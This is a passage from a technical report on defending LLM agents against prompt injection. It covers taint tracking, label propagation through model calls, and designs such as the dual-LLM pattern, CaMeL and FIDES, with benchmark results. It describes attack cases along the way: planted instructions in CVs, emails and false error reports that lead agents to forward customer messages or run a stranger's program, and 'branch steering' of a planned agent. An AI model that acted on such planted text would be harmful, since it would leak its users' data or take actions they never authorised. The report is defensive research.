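CodeQL's default settings treat only data from network requests as tainted, according to GitHub's guide to editing the default setup. Developers can add files and databases as sources, but this option is still in preview and works only for Java, Kotlin and C#, so it doesn't help with the JavaScript query for system prompts.

Suppose a company writes its own sales software, in which one function saves a visitor's enquiry in a database and another reads it weeks later to build a prompt. By default, the analyser tracks the enquiry into the database but treats the data read back out as clean. This default is reasonable, because marking everything in the database as tainted would raise an alarm about every product name and price.

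A log line is harder still. The programs that write, forward, store and read it have different owners and often use different languages, so no single scan covers all their code. The likely results for some of the routes in this report are:

| Route | Where the trail breaks | What a scan would probably report |
|---|---|---|
| Text from a web request, placed directly in a system prompt | Nowhere | A warning in CodeQL's standard JavaScript scan |
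| The same text in a user message | Nowhere | A warning only from the low-precision query |
| A form entry, saved and later added to a prompt | At the database | No warning by default |
| A log line from a cloud store | Before the assistant's own code begins | No warning unless the developer marks log fields as sources |
| A false error report from Sentry's MCP server | At Sentry | No sign that a stranger wrote it |
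| Model output that the same program runs as a command | Nowhere after the model | A warning from TaintP2X, whoever wrote the prompt |

The method transfers best in the last row, where the source and sink are in one program, scans take few resources, and developers have reliable fixes for unsafe commands and database queries. Finding where fields enter prompts works well only in the first row. It is much less useful for the disclosed attacks, since nearly all of them used text that a system had stored first.

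Developers can partly close this gap by declaring sources themselves. For a log assistant, they could mark the user agent and referrer as untrusted when the program reads them from the log store, and leave the status code and observed address as trusted. The analyser wouldn't have to follow the text through the web server or the cloud company, because the field's name indicates who could have written it. Someone would have to keep the list of fields up to date, and the list wouldn't distinguish an employee's notes from a visitor's entry in the same field. Perl's rule that all file input is tainted needs no list, but it taints the observed address along with the user agent.

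Ideally, the store would keep a label with each value and return both, as TaintDroid did with files. TaintDroid could do this because it controlled the whole phone, whereas a log line passes through systems that belong to several companies, which would all have to preserve the label and agree on what it means. In the Ghostjacking attack, even if Sentry had labelled the parts of its error reports that came from outside, the label would have reached the next agent only if Sentry had also attached it to the advice its own model wrote.

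## Can a taint label be followed through the model itself?

A log field or an error report may arrive with a label, but the model returns plain text with no labels attached. In ordinary code, a taint tracker can follow a value from one variable to the next, but a model call has no such variables. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) point out in *GIF* that any token in a prompt may influence any token in the response.

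The cause is attention, the mechanism that most language models use to combine information from different parts of a text. At each position, the model gives every earlier position a weight and mixes in information from each in proportion to its weight. The usual formula can make a weight tiny but never exactly zero. So when a model summarises the old Netscape browser's visit, every word of the summary draws at least slightly on the browser string, even if the summary mentions only the status code.

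Searching the response for copied words would miss much of this influence, because models paraphrase, translate and shorten what they receive, and can use a text without repeating any of it. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes an email that poses as a company policy and leads an agent to forward customers' messages to an outsider. The body of each forwarded message contains none of the email's wording, because the email affected only the agent's decision to forward them.

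### The safe rule and label creep

The safe rule is to give the response the most restrictive label of anything in the prompt. If the items in the prompt have labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, then:

ℓ(response) = ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ

If the only labels are trusted and untrusted, one untrusted item in the prompt makes the whole response untrusted. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which describes the agent system FIDES, applies this rule to every message and tool description. If the response is a tool call, both the choice of tool and the arguments get that label. The rule therefore covers paraphrases and changed decisions without detecting either, and it catches every flow of untrusted content if the inputs are labeled correctly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) still describes label propagation through models as an open problem and treats this rule as the only safe assumption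 for now.

The drawback is label creep. Suppose 5% of a company's customer records contain a field written by an outsider, and an agent puts 50 records into a prompt. If the records are independent, the chance that none of them contains such a field is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so about 92% of responses end up untrusted. With 14 records, about half do. Cutting the share of affected records to 1% raises the chance of a 50-record prompt with no such field to 61%, but for a 200-record prompt the chance is only 13%.

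Real records are rarely independent. Enquiries from one web form tend to appear together in search results, which would leave more prompts completely clean than calculated. A web server's access log is worse because nearly every line has a User-Agent string, so the first line is enough to taint the prompt.

The label also spreads from one step to the next, because an agent's earlier responses and tool results usually stay in its prompt. Once the agent has read one visitor's enquiry, everything it generates in that session is untrusted. Blocking untrusted actions would then stop it from sending any email. If a person had to approve untrusted actions instead, they would have to review nearly every action, and the label would no longer help them decide which ones deserve attention.

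The strict rule's error rate depends on the task. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied model calls in open-source programs and found that only 12% to 14% of the inputs had no visible effect on the output. For calls like these, the strict rule would be right about seven times in eight. It is probably wrong more often for an agent that retrieves 50 records to answer a question about one of them.

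### Running the model again without the outsider's text

In *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024) proposed keeping only the labels of inputs that the response needed. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the model on everything and keep the response.
2. Leave out all the items above some less restrictive label, such as all the untrusted ones, and measure how likely the model would be to generate the same response from the rest.
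3. If the response is still nearly as likely, run the model again on the remaining items only.
4. Return the new response with the less restrictive label, and discard the first one.

Step 2 uses perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model seems to be choosing between at each position. For a response of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is (p₁p₂…pₙ)^(−1/n). Suppose an engineer asks how many requests failed, and the model gives each token of its answer a probability of 0.9 when it has the full log records. The perplexity is 1/0.9, or about 1.11. If the probabilities fall to 0.8 without the User-Agent strings, the perplexity rises by 0.14 to 1.25. That increase is below the limit of 0.2 that Siddiqui and colleagues used in one experiment, so the software would run the model again without those strings. If the probabilities fell to 0.5, the increase would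 be 0.89 and the answer would stay untrusted.

The tests used two Llama 2 models, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. The first test set had 64 questions about invented people, each with 14 differently labeled documents, which allows 16,384 combinations. The method found exactly the right combinations for 55 of the 64 questions with either model. Asking the model which documents it had used worked for 1 of 63 questions with the smaller model and 8 of 63 with the larger one.

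Results were weaker on news articles. Of 3,465 questions about pairs of reliable and unreliable articles, 647 had an answer that didn't need the unreliable one. The method relaxed the label in 57% of those cases with the smaller model and 39% with the larger one. With the smaller model, 23% of the relaxed labels wrongly left out an article that the answer depended on.

The third set contained 40 short conversations with an agent that searched the web, email or a calendar. The untrusted result was unnecessary in 20 of them. The method relaxed the label in 17 of those 20 with the smaller model and 19 with the larger one. Asking the model did much better than in the first test, succeeding in 9 of the 20 with the smaller model and 16 with the larger one.

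With two labels, the method adds one scoring step and, if the label can change, one more run. With many unrelated labels, the number of model calls can grow exponentially with the number of documents.

A wrong estimate in step 2 can make the answer worse, but it can't put the outsider's words into the answer, because the model never received them in the second run. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore claim that this protection is guaranteed even if the planted text skews the estimate. They acknowledge that an outsider can still degrade the service by adding distracting text that changes the first response, so that the answer keeps its untrusted label and the agent can't use it.

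The guarantee also depends on the initial labels being correct. The paper presents it as an advantage that a trusted source can endorse a claim by repeating it. That makes sense if an IT administrator has checked the claim, but if a salesperson pastes a visitor's enquiry into a note without checking it, the enquiry gets a trusted label and stays in the prompt for the second run.

Many log assistants can get the same protection more simply. If the developer knows in advance that the answer must be trusted, the software can leave the untrusted fields out from the start, as Siddiqui and colleagues point out. Their search is more useful when nobody knows yet how the answer will be used, as when one employee reads a saved summary and another later attaches it to an order.

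### Estimating what the response used

Other methods try to identify which inputs affected a response without generating a new response. An obvious one removes an input and checks whether the original response becomes less likely. This fails when the prompt contains the same information twice, because removing one copy leaves the other. Such repetition is common in logs, since the same browser may send the same string with every request. Siddiqui and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by removing all the untrusted items together.

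Štorek and colleagues' method, GIF, instead measures how sensitive the model's output is to each part of the prompt. It estimates how much a reader could learn from the next token about small random changes to the numbers that represent that part. In their example, a job applicant's CV contains a planted instruction to recommend the applicant. GIF attributed 82 bits of influence on the recommendation to that instruction, 27 to the employer's hiring criteria and 16 to the rest of the prompt.

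Xu and colleagues built a tool, Sightline, that uses the model's attention weights to decide which inputs' labels to keep. A heavily weighted input may still have no effect on the response, so they trained a simple statistical classifier to recognise which patterns of attention indicate real use. The classifier scores each input, and Sightline drops the labels of those below a threshold. To set the threshold, they took inputs known to have affected an output, one from each of about 1,000 groups of related projects, and used the tenth-lowest score. About 1% of real influences should fall below it.

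The evaluation compared Sightline with seven other methods on 2,842 model calls from projects outside Sightline's training data, using four small open models. Three large models judged which inputs had affected each output. The table gives results for one of the small models, Qwen3-8B, with every method set to miss about 1% of real influences. The ranking score is the chance of ranking an input that affected the output above one that did not, so guessing scores 50%. The times cover all four small models.

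| Method | Unnecessary labels removed | Ranking score with two extra copies of the text | Time compared with Sightline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline | 65.6% | 99.0% | 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call |
| Replace the input with an alternative | 22.2% | 91.8% | 1.5 to 2.8 times, plus about 16 seconds to write the alternative |
| Remove the input | 14.1% | 67.1% | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| GIF, adapted to cover 32 tokens | 0.6% | 73.3% | 7 to 14 times |

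GIF did badly here partly because it measures influence by how much small changes to the prompt alter the next token's probabilities. When a model is nearly certain of its next token, those probabilities hardly move, even if a different input would have led to a different answer. A log assistant that labels a request "harmless" with 99.9% confidence would produce a very weak signal, although the request may have completely determined the label.

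Štorek and colleagues report much better results on three sets of tests involving attacks and leaks, where GIF found nearly all the harmful flows. A high detection rate doesn't show how many false alarms a method raises, so they add a language model as a second stage to filter those out. With that stage, GIF matched or beat GPT-5.5 used alone as a judge and cost up to 81 times less. Xu and colleagues reimplemented every rival method and counted any visible use of an input, so their table doesn't directly contradict these results.

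Sightline was tested by replaying attacks from AgentDojo on an agent that used Qwen3-8B. With a miss rate of up to 5% allowed, Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels. None of the 34 harmful tool calls got past a policy that blocked actions with untrusted labels.

### Auditing an agent after it has run

NeuroTaint, the tool in *Ghost in the Agent*, looks for influence over a whole session and reports it afterwards. The user first lists which tools return outsiders' text and which can do harm. While the agent works, NeuroTaint builds a graph of its tool calls and of anything it saves or retrieves. For each potentially harmful call, it then goes through these checks and stops at the first match:

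1. Look for a random marker that NeuroTaint added to the outsider's text when it arrived.
2. Measure how much of the wording the text and the call have in common.
3. Compare their meanings, using lists of numbers that represent sentences.
4. Compare the call with smaller pieces of the text, in case the relevant passage is a small part of a long page.
5. Ask a language model whether the agent would still have made the call if a neutral placeholder had replaced the text.

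The fifth check is for influence on a decision. The judge reads two versions of the history and predicts what the agent would have done. If several sources could have led to the call, NeuroTaint tests them one at a time, so it may have the same trouble with repeated text as the removal method.

Cai and colleagues built TaintBench, a test set of 400 scenarios on 20 agent frameworks. Half of the scenarios were designed so that an outsider's text would influence a sensitive action. NeuroTaint detected 187 of those 200 cases and raised 16 false alarms in the other 200. It found 37 of the 40 cases that depended mainly on the fifth check. Most of the 13 misses involved text that the agent had paraphrased repeatedly. The audit added an average of 0.25 seconds per step, and each question to the judge used about 457 tokens.

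These results probably overstate how well the tool works. Cai and colleagues designed both the tool and the test, and they raised the threshold for a match in meaning from the usual 0.60 to 0.95 for what they call "safe-control policies". If those policies belong to the harmless scenarios, as the name suggests, the higher threshold would have reduced false alarms in a way that isn't possible when nobody knows in advance which sessions are harmless.

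The comparison with FIDES is also less informative than it looks. Cai and colleagues' version of FIDES detected only 108 of the 200 cases and raised 106 false alarms. False alarms are expected from a cautious system, but the strict rule shouldn't miss a changed decision within a session, because it labels the choice of tool as well as the arguments. On four of the frameworks, their version raised no alarm in any of the 80 scenarios, which suggests it wasn't applying the strict rule there.

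Even a false alarm rate of 8% would be a problem where real flows are rare. If 100 of every 10,000 sessions contained a real flow, NeuroTaint would find about 94 of them and raise about 790 false alarms. Ordinary sessions may cause fewer false alarms, since the test included some deliberately difficult harmless cases. Having a second model review the alarms can also help. When Claude Opus 4.6 checked NeuroTaint's 203 alarms, it dismissed all 16 false ones and kept 179 of the 187 real ones. Someone still has to decide which real flows matter, because many are harmless, as when an agent emails a colleague the summary of a web page it was asked to read.

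### Labels that outlast a session

Many agents save notes for later, and the label has to be saved with them. In one of Cai and colleagues' scenarios, an agent stores a confidential financial forecast and uses it in a report several days later. The second session contains no trace of where the forecast came from. NeuroTaint therefore writes the labels into the metadata of the saved note, saves its graph when the session ends, and restores both when the agent next needs them. It missed 2 of the 30 test cases in which information passed between sessions or between agents.

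*SPA* (2026) uses stored labels to control actions instead of auditing them. Each item that the agent saves keeps its label, and the software checks every step of a later plan before allowing it. For a step that uses items x₁ to xₙ, the label is:

λ(step) = pc ⊔ λ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ λ(xₙ)

The term pc is the label of whatever determined that the step would run. Suppose a plan is to email the finance team if a customer's enquiry mentions a refund. Even if the email contains only fixed text, the step is untrusted because the customer's words triggered it.

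A customer database could work similarly. The web form would label a visitor's enquiry as untrusted when it arrived, and the label would still be there when an employee asked about the lead weeks later. If the employee had added notes to the same field, the whole field would stay untrusted. The software could treat notes in a separate field differently, as long as the employee hadn't pasted in the visitor's words.

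Memory makes label creep worse, because a saved summary inherits the labels of everything used to write it. In the earlier example, a summary of 50 records had an 8% chance of being clean. If an agent writes one such summary each day and combines five of them into a weekly report, the chance that the report is clean is 0.95²⁵⁰, or about 1 in 370,000. Deleting the original records would not help, since the summaries would still be untrusted. To make a summary trusted, someone would have to check and endorse it, or the agent would have to rewrite it from trusted fields only.

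### Wrappers for running programs

Two proposals from 2026 would add taint tracking to existing agents, but neither has been built or tested. Lan and colleagues, who measured leaks through page titles and meta descriptions, suggest marking all text from a web page as tainted when it arrives. Any tool call that the text influenced would inherit the mark. Before a marked call made a network request or used a password, the software could block it, ask the user or record it for review.

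Munirathinam sketches a more specific design, a `TaintedString` object that stores a piece of text with a record of its origin. When a program joins or cuts the text, the new object keeps the record. A check before each tool call would raise an error if an argument came from an untrusted source and had not passed through a sanitiser. The analysis is dynamic, so developers would not have to analyse the whole program.

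A wrapper of this kind would work well in the code that assembles a prompt. In the log assistant, it could keep the User-Agent string's label when the template joins the string to the status code. But the program then sends the prompt to the model as plain characters, and the response comes back as a new string with no record of its origin. The wrapper then needs another way to choose a label for the response. It could apply the strict rule, which leads to label creep, or rely on an estimate like Sightline's. Neither proposal describes a new way to measure influence inside the model.

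Munirathinam's default labels would also need refining for metadata fields. By default, the results of a tool call are untrusted unless the tool is known to be safe. A company's own log store might well count as safe, and a stranger's browser string would then be trusted along with the status code. The developer would have to label each field in a result separately.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines a small programming language that tracks labels around model calls and guarantees noninterference, which roughly means that changing the untrusted inputs can't change the probabilities of the trusted outputs. The guarantee doesn't depend on the model resisting planted text, because the labels are outside the model. It doesn't cover what someone could learn from whether a program finishes.

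### Can an estimate support a guarantee?

Štorek and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both give machine-checked proofs, but what they prove is narrower than a promise to catch every attack. GIF's bound is:

I(U; Y) ≤ GIF(τ) + o(τ)

Here I(U; Y) is the information that the next token, Y, reveals about U, a random change of size τ to one part of the prompt. The error term o(τ) becomes negligible as τ approaches zero, so the bound covers only very small changes to the existing text. Someone who fills in a form can replace the whole text, and the bound doesn't apply to a change that large.

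Xu and colleagues prove that this gap matters by constructing a simple model in which the measured sensitivity is about 4 in 100 million, yet changing the input reverses the answer. They also prove that a very small attention weight can't rule out that an input determined the response, a limit that applies to their own tool. None of the 11,746 real influences they examined in Qwen3-8B had an attention weight that small, so the problem may be rare in ordinary use.

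Sightline instead has a statistical guarantee, which limits how often it misses a real influence on average. The guarantee holds if new calls resemble the ones used to set the threshold. That is reasonable to assume for ordinary traffic, but attackers choose their text and have good reason to look for unusual cases. In the AgentDojo test, the examples used to set the threshold came from the same set of attacks as the test. Even if they had come from a different set, a result of 0 failures out of 34 would be consistent with a true failure rate of about 10%, by the method used earlier for *LogJack*. The adapted attacks of Nasr and colleagues are a good reason not to rely on tests that use fixed attacks.

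*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing yes-or-no labels with graded ones that record how much information a response carries about each input. This could make audits more useful, but a security policy would still need a cut-off, and the amount of information is a poor guide to harm. For example, a few words are enough to change the recipient of an email, while a long, harmless summary may draw on thousands.

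Estimated influence is therefore good enough for detection and audit, but it can't by itself guarantee protection against an attacker. An investigator can use it to find which of 50 records probably led to a strange action, and a company can use it to find confidential text that an employee's agent has used by accident. A miss rate of 1% is a useful figure in those cases because nobody is trying to cause a miss. Siddiqui and colleagues can promise more because they use their estimate only to decide whether a second run is worth trying, and the protection comes from leaving the untrusted text out of that run.

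The second run is possible only when the trusted inputs are enough to answer the question. An agent can count failed requests without the browser strings, but it can't reply to an enquiry without reading it or explain a crash without the error message. For the last two tasks, the response must stay untrusted, and any firm protection must come from limiting what the agent can do with the response.

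## Can an agent be built so that field text cannot choose its actions?

An agent can be built this way if the model that chooses its actions never reads the field. Several designs enforce this with ordinary software, so the protection doesn't depend on a model recognising or resisting a planted instruction. An outsider's text can still make a summary false. The designs also work badly when the right action depends on what the text says, such as when an agent has to fix a fault described in an error message.

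The simplest precaution is to give an agent only the tools its job requires, which security engineers call least privilege. A log assistant that can only search and display records can't change a company's DNS settings, whatever it reads. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a strict version in which the model picks from a list of fixed actions and never receives the results. But many useful jobs require both reading outsiders' text and using a tool that could do harm. For these, the paper proposes designing the agent so that once it has taken in untrusted input, that input cannot trigger a harmful action.

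### Two models and a controller

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads outsiders' text but has no tools. A controller, written as ordinary software, passes data between them.

Suppose an engineer requests a summary of the latest log entry. The privileged model requests the entry, and the controller fetches it, stores it as `$VAR1` and passes only that name to the privileged model. The privileged model then requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller puts the entry's text into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the resulting summary as `$VAR2`. Finally, the privileged model sends the controller an instruction to display `$VAR2` to the engineer, without ever having received the text of the entry or the summary.

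Willison allowed one exception, for answers the controller can check. If the quarantined model sorts an entry into one of a few fixed categories, the controller can confirm that the answer is one of those categories and pass it on. Replacing a User-Agent string with a browser name from a fixed list works in much the same way.

Willison called the proposal "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and because one bug that lets text through to the privileged model undoes the protection. The proposal also doesn't stop planted text from changing what a reply contains. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal study of agent designs, includes an example in which planted text leads the quarantined model to copy private notes into a reply. The privileged model's plan always included sending a reply, so the notes are sent without the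 text adding any action.

### CaMeL: the plan as a program

CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind published in 2025, builds on Willison's design and addresses that gap by tracking where each value came from. It works in four steps:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program, before the system fetches any outside data.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. If a line requires understanding a piece of text, the interpreter sends the text to a quarantined model.
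3. The interpreter keeps a label on every value, recording its sources and who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their labels.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. It can then make the call, block it or ask the user.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate the approach with a request to send today's schedule to the user's boss. The program's three lines read the calendar, have a model format the events, and email the result. A stranger's event title can change what the email says, but it can't add a fourth line or change the boss's address, because the steps and the address were fixed before the program read the calendar.

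The labels must also cover the program's choices, as they do in *SPA* through its pc term. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* gives an example in which the plan takes one of two actions depending on a private note, so someone who can see the action learns something about the note.

### FIDES: hiding only the untrusted parts

Microsoft's FIDES differs from CaMeL in that its planner chooses one action at a time and can read some of the results. According to *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, each value has two labels. The integrity label records whether the value is trusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it. When a program combines two values, only people on both lists may read the result:

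{Alice, Bob} ∩ {Alice, Carol} = {Alice}

When a tool returns a record, FIDES compares the integrity label of each field with that of the planner's context, meaning everything the planner has read so far. It leaves trusted fields visible and replaces untrusted ones with variable names. The planner can pass a variable to a tool unread, or ask a quarantined model about it. It can also open the variable, but the planner's context then becomes untrusted and the policy restricts its later actions.

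The software can limit the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, or to a fixed list, so that the answer can't contain an instruction, though it may still be wrong. An answer chosen from k options carries at most log₂ k bits, which is one bit for yes or no and three bits for a list of eight. The label includes the answer's type, so a policy can let a one-bit answer influence an action that the policy would block if the answer were free text.

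Two basic policies cover most tool calls. An agent may take an action with consequences, such as a payment, only if the context and the arguments are trusted. It may send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it. Developers can relax these rules for particular arguments, for example by requiring a message's recipient to be trusted but allowing untrusted text in its body.

FIDES doesn't stop an observer from learning something from the order of an agent's actions. Its designers accept this because a stricter rule would block almost every publicly visible action once the agent had read anything private.

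### From failed log-ins to a ticket

Suppose an engineer asks an agent built this way to summarise last night's failed log-ins and open a ticket for the security team. The developer has written a wrapper around the log-search tool that labels each field:

| Field | Who determines it | Integrity label | What the planner receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | The server | Trusted | The value |
| Network address | The server, from the connection | Trusted | The value |
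| Outcome | The server | Trusted | The value |
| Account name | Whoever tried to sign in | Untrusted | A variable name |
| User agent | The visitor's software | Untrusted | A variable name |

The confidentiality label on all five fields allows only the company's engineers and security staff to read them.

An ordinary function counts the failures from each address, and its result stays trusted. The planner then asks the quarantined model to describe the account names, for example whether someone tried one name many times or many names once. That description goes into an untrusted variable. The planner can now request the ticket, and might also propose other actions:

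| Proposed action | Relevant labels | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Open a ticket in the security queue, with the counts and the description | The context and the choice of queue are trusted. The policy accepts untrusted text in the notes, and everyone who can see the queue may read the log. | Allowed |
| Lock the account named in the log | The account name is untrusted | Needs approval |
| Email the description to an outside contractor | The contractor is not on the list of permitted readers | Needs approval |

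It makes sense to require approval before locking an account, even if no model is involved, because anyone can get an employee locked out by repeatedly typing that employee's name into a sign-in page.

The planner never reads the account name, so an instruction there can't open a second ticket or change the queue. The instruction could still make the description false, as planted text did in the SpiderLabs tests. The ticket would contain the correct addresses because a program copied them from the log, so a careful analyst could notice the contradiction.

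The description also has to keep its untrusted label inside the ticket system. Otherwise, another agent might read the ticket as a colleague's work and act on it, much as Cursor accepted the advice that Seer had taken from a false error report. For this reason, the quarantined model's output in *SPA* inherits the labels of its input.

### Results on AgentDojo

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* tested FIDES on AgentDojo, whose tasks cover office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging. In the attacks, the outsider was assumed to know which tools the agent had. The table gives results with GPT-4o. Its counts of successful attacks exclude cases the benchmark misjudged, and its completion rates are averages across the four areas in tests without attacks.

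| Agent | Successful attacks, no policy checks | Successful attacks, with checks | Tasks completed, no checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent that reads everything | 152 | 0 | 84% | 42% |
| Agent that can't open variables or query them | 0 | 0 | 47% | 46% |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 | 61% | 50% |

The policy checks stopped every attack, even on the basic agent. Under those checks, FIDES completed more tasks than the basic agent, by 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model. But with GPT-4o, FIDES still completed about 40% fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. Stronger models will probably reduce this gap, since some failures came from GPT-4o confusing variable names or making unnecessary calls.

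The zeros depend on two favourable conditions. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so they labelled the data knowing where the attacks would be. A developer has to decide which fields to distrust without such a list, and an outsider's field wrongly marked as trusted would reach the planner. The researchers also didn't count attacks that only changed some text without altering the agent's actions or leaking private data, so a false log summary would not have counted as a successful attack.

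A much simpler defence, Tool Filter, has the model discard the tools it doesn't need before it starts a task. It uses no labels and let through 20 attacks, about as many as FIDES without policy checks. This is a form of least privilege, but it can't help when the task needs the same tool as the attack.

Hidden variables also make an agent slower and more expensive to run, because each question to the quarantined model is another model call. The designers of FIDES did not try to make it efficient, and they suggest combining several questions into one call. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, says such methods add enough running time to limit their use in agents that have to respond quickly.

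### Counting approvals as well as tasks

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that CaMeL and FIDES can reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. It argues that the usual comparison is unfair because the protected agent must work alone, while many real agents without such protection ask a person to approve every consequential action. The paper therefore counts how many approvals each agent would need.

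Their own agent, Prudentia, adds planning to FIDES. It knows the labels and policies, so it can look for a plan that complies with them, and it has to justify opening an untrusted variable. These are the results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini:

| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Approvals needed across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, approval for every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
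| Basic agent with labels and policy checks | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | About 17 |

This is a good argument for labels in products that already ask for many approvals. It is less convincing for companies that let their agents act freely, because labels would add interruptions.

Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, a set of attacks on browser agents working in copies of GitLab and Reddit. No attack succeeded, and the agent needed no approvals. Attacks diverted the basic agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and site. Prudentia took about as many steps as the basic agent. However, the only user tasks were posting a comment and upvoting a post, which an agent can do without reading what strangers have written.

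That test marked users' posts as untrusted and everything else on the page, including buttons and text boxes, as trusted. That is reasonable for an honest site, but a hostile owner's form labels would have reached the planner, so the test doesn't cover attacks like the one in *EIA*.

### When the right action is in the log

Some tasks require an agent to carry out instructions contained in text. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, for example, the user may ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so FIDES blocks the resulting payment, as its designers intended. About 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks depend on retrieved data in this way, compared with 5% of the office tasks.

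Debugging has the same difficulty. The agents in the Agentjacking tests ran a stranger's program because a false error report contained a recommendation to run it. But a genuine report may contain the clue needed for the right repair, and an agent that never acts on reports can't fix the faults they describe.

A developer can keep some of this ability by approving a list of repairs for the quarantined model to choose from. After reading an error, it could answer "restart the service", "return to the previous version" or "ask an engineer". A false report might then cause an unnecessary restart, but it couldn't make the agent download a program. The agent also couldn't make repairs that aren't on the list, which rules out most changes to code.

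A plan can include many such choices. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The planner writes a program that covers every situation it expects, such as a cookie notice covering the page, and a quarantined model identifies which situation has occurred. The programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, the system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models without this restriction.

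Foerster and colleagues then showed that an outsider could influence which branch the program took, which they call "branch steering". In one test, the agent clicked on an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice and landed on the attacker's site. The program did only what its planner had written, but that included clicking on whatever the quarantined model identified as a cookie notice. The damage depends on what each branch permits, so developers have to check the less likely branches too.

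### Who approves, and what do they see?

If the policy blocks an action that the user wants, the remaining option is to ask a person to approve it. Willison expected this to fail because people would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. Kolluri and colleagues accept that frequent requests make people careless. They propose asking less often and letting the policy software decide when to ask, so that planted text can't make the agent skip the request.

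Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse an untrusted text, which means checking it and deciding to treat it as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. But a user who overlooks one planted item has allowed the agent to act on all ten without asking again. Endorsement is safer for a short, fully visible text than for a 42,000-character form field or a PDF with hidden words.

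Kolluri and colleagues chose not to offer a similar shortcut for releasing private data, because whether someone should receive it depends on the situation. They leave the design of the approval screen to later work, but suggest showing where the data came from and how far the system trusts it. That would help an analyst more than simply asking whether to continue. They assumed in their experiments that people would approve legitimate actions and stop attacks, so the results don't show how well real users would make these decisions.

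### Newer research systems

Private data can also leak without any planted instruction. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) studied personal assistants that receive requests from outsiders. In one attack, the outsider presented a request for private details as ordinary work on a shared document. Existing defences relied on the assistant to recognise requests for information, which it often failed to do.

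The FLOWSEAL system labels sensitive records by owner and checks every attempt to write or share, whether or not the assistant has noticed a privacy question. It reduced the leak rate in the shared-document attack from 52.2% to 0.5%. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best rival. A model still decides whether a proposed text reveals a protected record, but that model isn't given the outsider's conversation with the assistant.

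Shim and colleagues left prompt injection out of their study, so these rates don't show how FLOWSEAL would handle planted instructions. The approach could still help with form entries like the one in ForcedLeak, which Noma wrote partly as questions, because checking what leaves the system doesn't require deciding whether such a question is an instruction.

Other systems check where an action came from. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) presents ProvenanceGuard, which examines in stages the origins of an agent's choice of tool and of the tool's arguments, and the agent's interpretation of the request. The study compares this with asking a model for a single verdict. Such a check could help a debugging agent that has to read untrusted text, but if a model makes the judgement, the check can be wrong in the same way as other estimates of influence.

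*AGATE* (2026) combines the origin of the data with a record of what the user or operator has authorised. It can treat an authorisation as used up after an action and keeps a ledger that connects later actions to earlier ones. This is meant to catch attacks whose individual steps each look acceptable. Its tests showed that checks that compare content are difficult because agents rewrite arguments and sometimes have good reason to reuse an outsider's words.

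*APPA* (2026) addresses the problem that many tools have no labels. Its design ensures that any action it permits with incomplete labels is one it would also permit with complete labels, so developers can start using it before they have labeled every tool and add the rest gradually.

### Products that use these designs

On 20 May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. By default, FIDES hides untrusted tool results from the main model, and a separate model without tools processes them. In its documentation, Microsoft suggests using a cheaper model for this and describes a trial mode that shows developers what FIDES's policies would have blocked.

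Microsoft's announcement, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), lists several limitations. Developers have to label their data sources. Label creep still occurs if the main model reads untrusted text directly. Approval requests name the blocked tool and the label responsible but explain little else.

Microsoft's announcement says the framework treats results from unlabeled tools as trusted, but its documentation says the default is untrusted. If a log-search tool were wrongly treated as trusted, it would pass every visitor's text straight to the planner. Developers should therefore label every tool and test what the planner receives.

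The access-management company C1 has built a related design into agents that approve or deny employees' requests for access to company systems. Querna's *Splitting AI Agents to Contain Prompt Injection* describes several agents with different levels of clearance, separated so that a compromised one can't reach the most important controls. This is the company's own account of its product and doesn't establish how well the separation resists attacks.

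### Labels for one block of text

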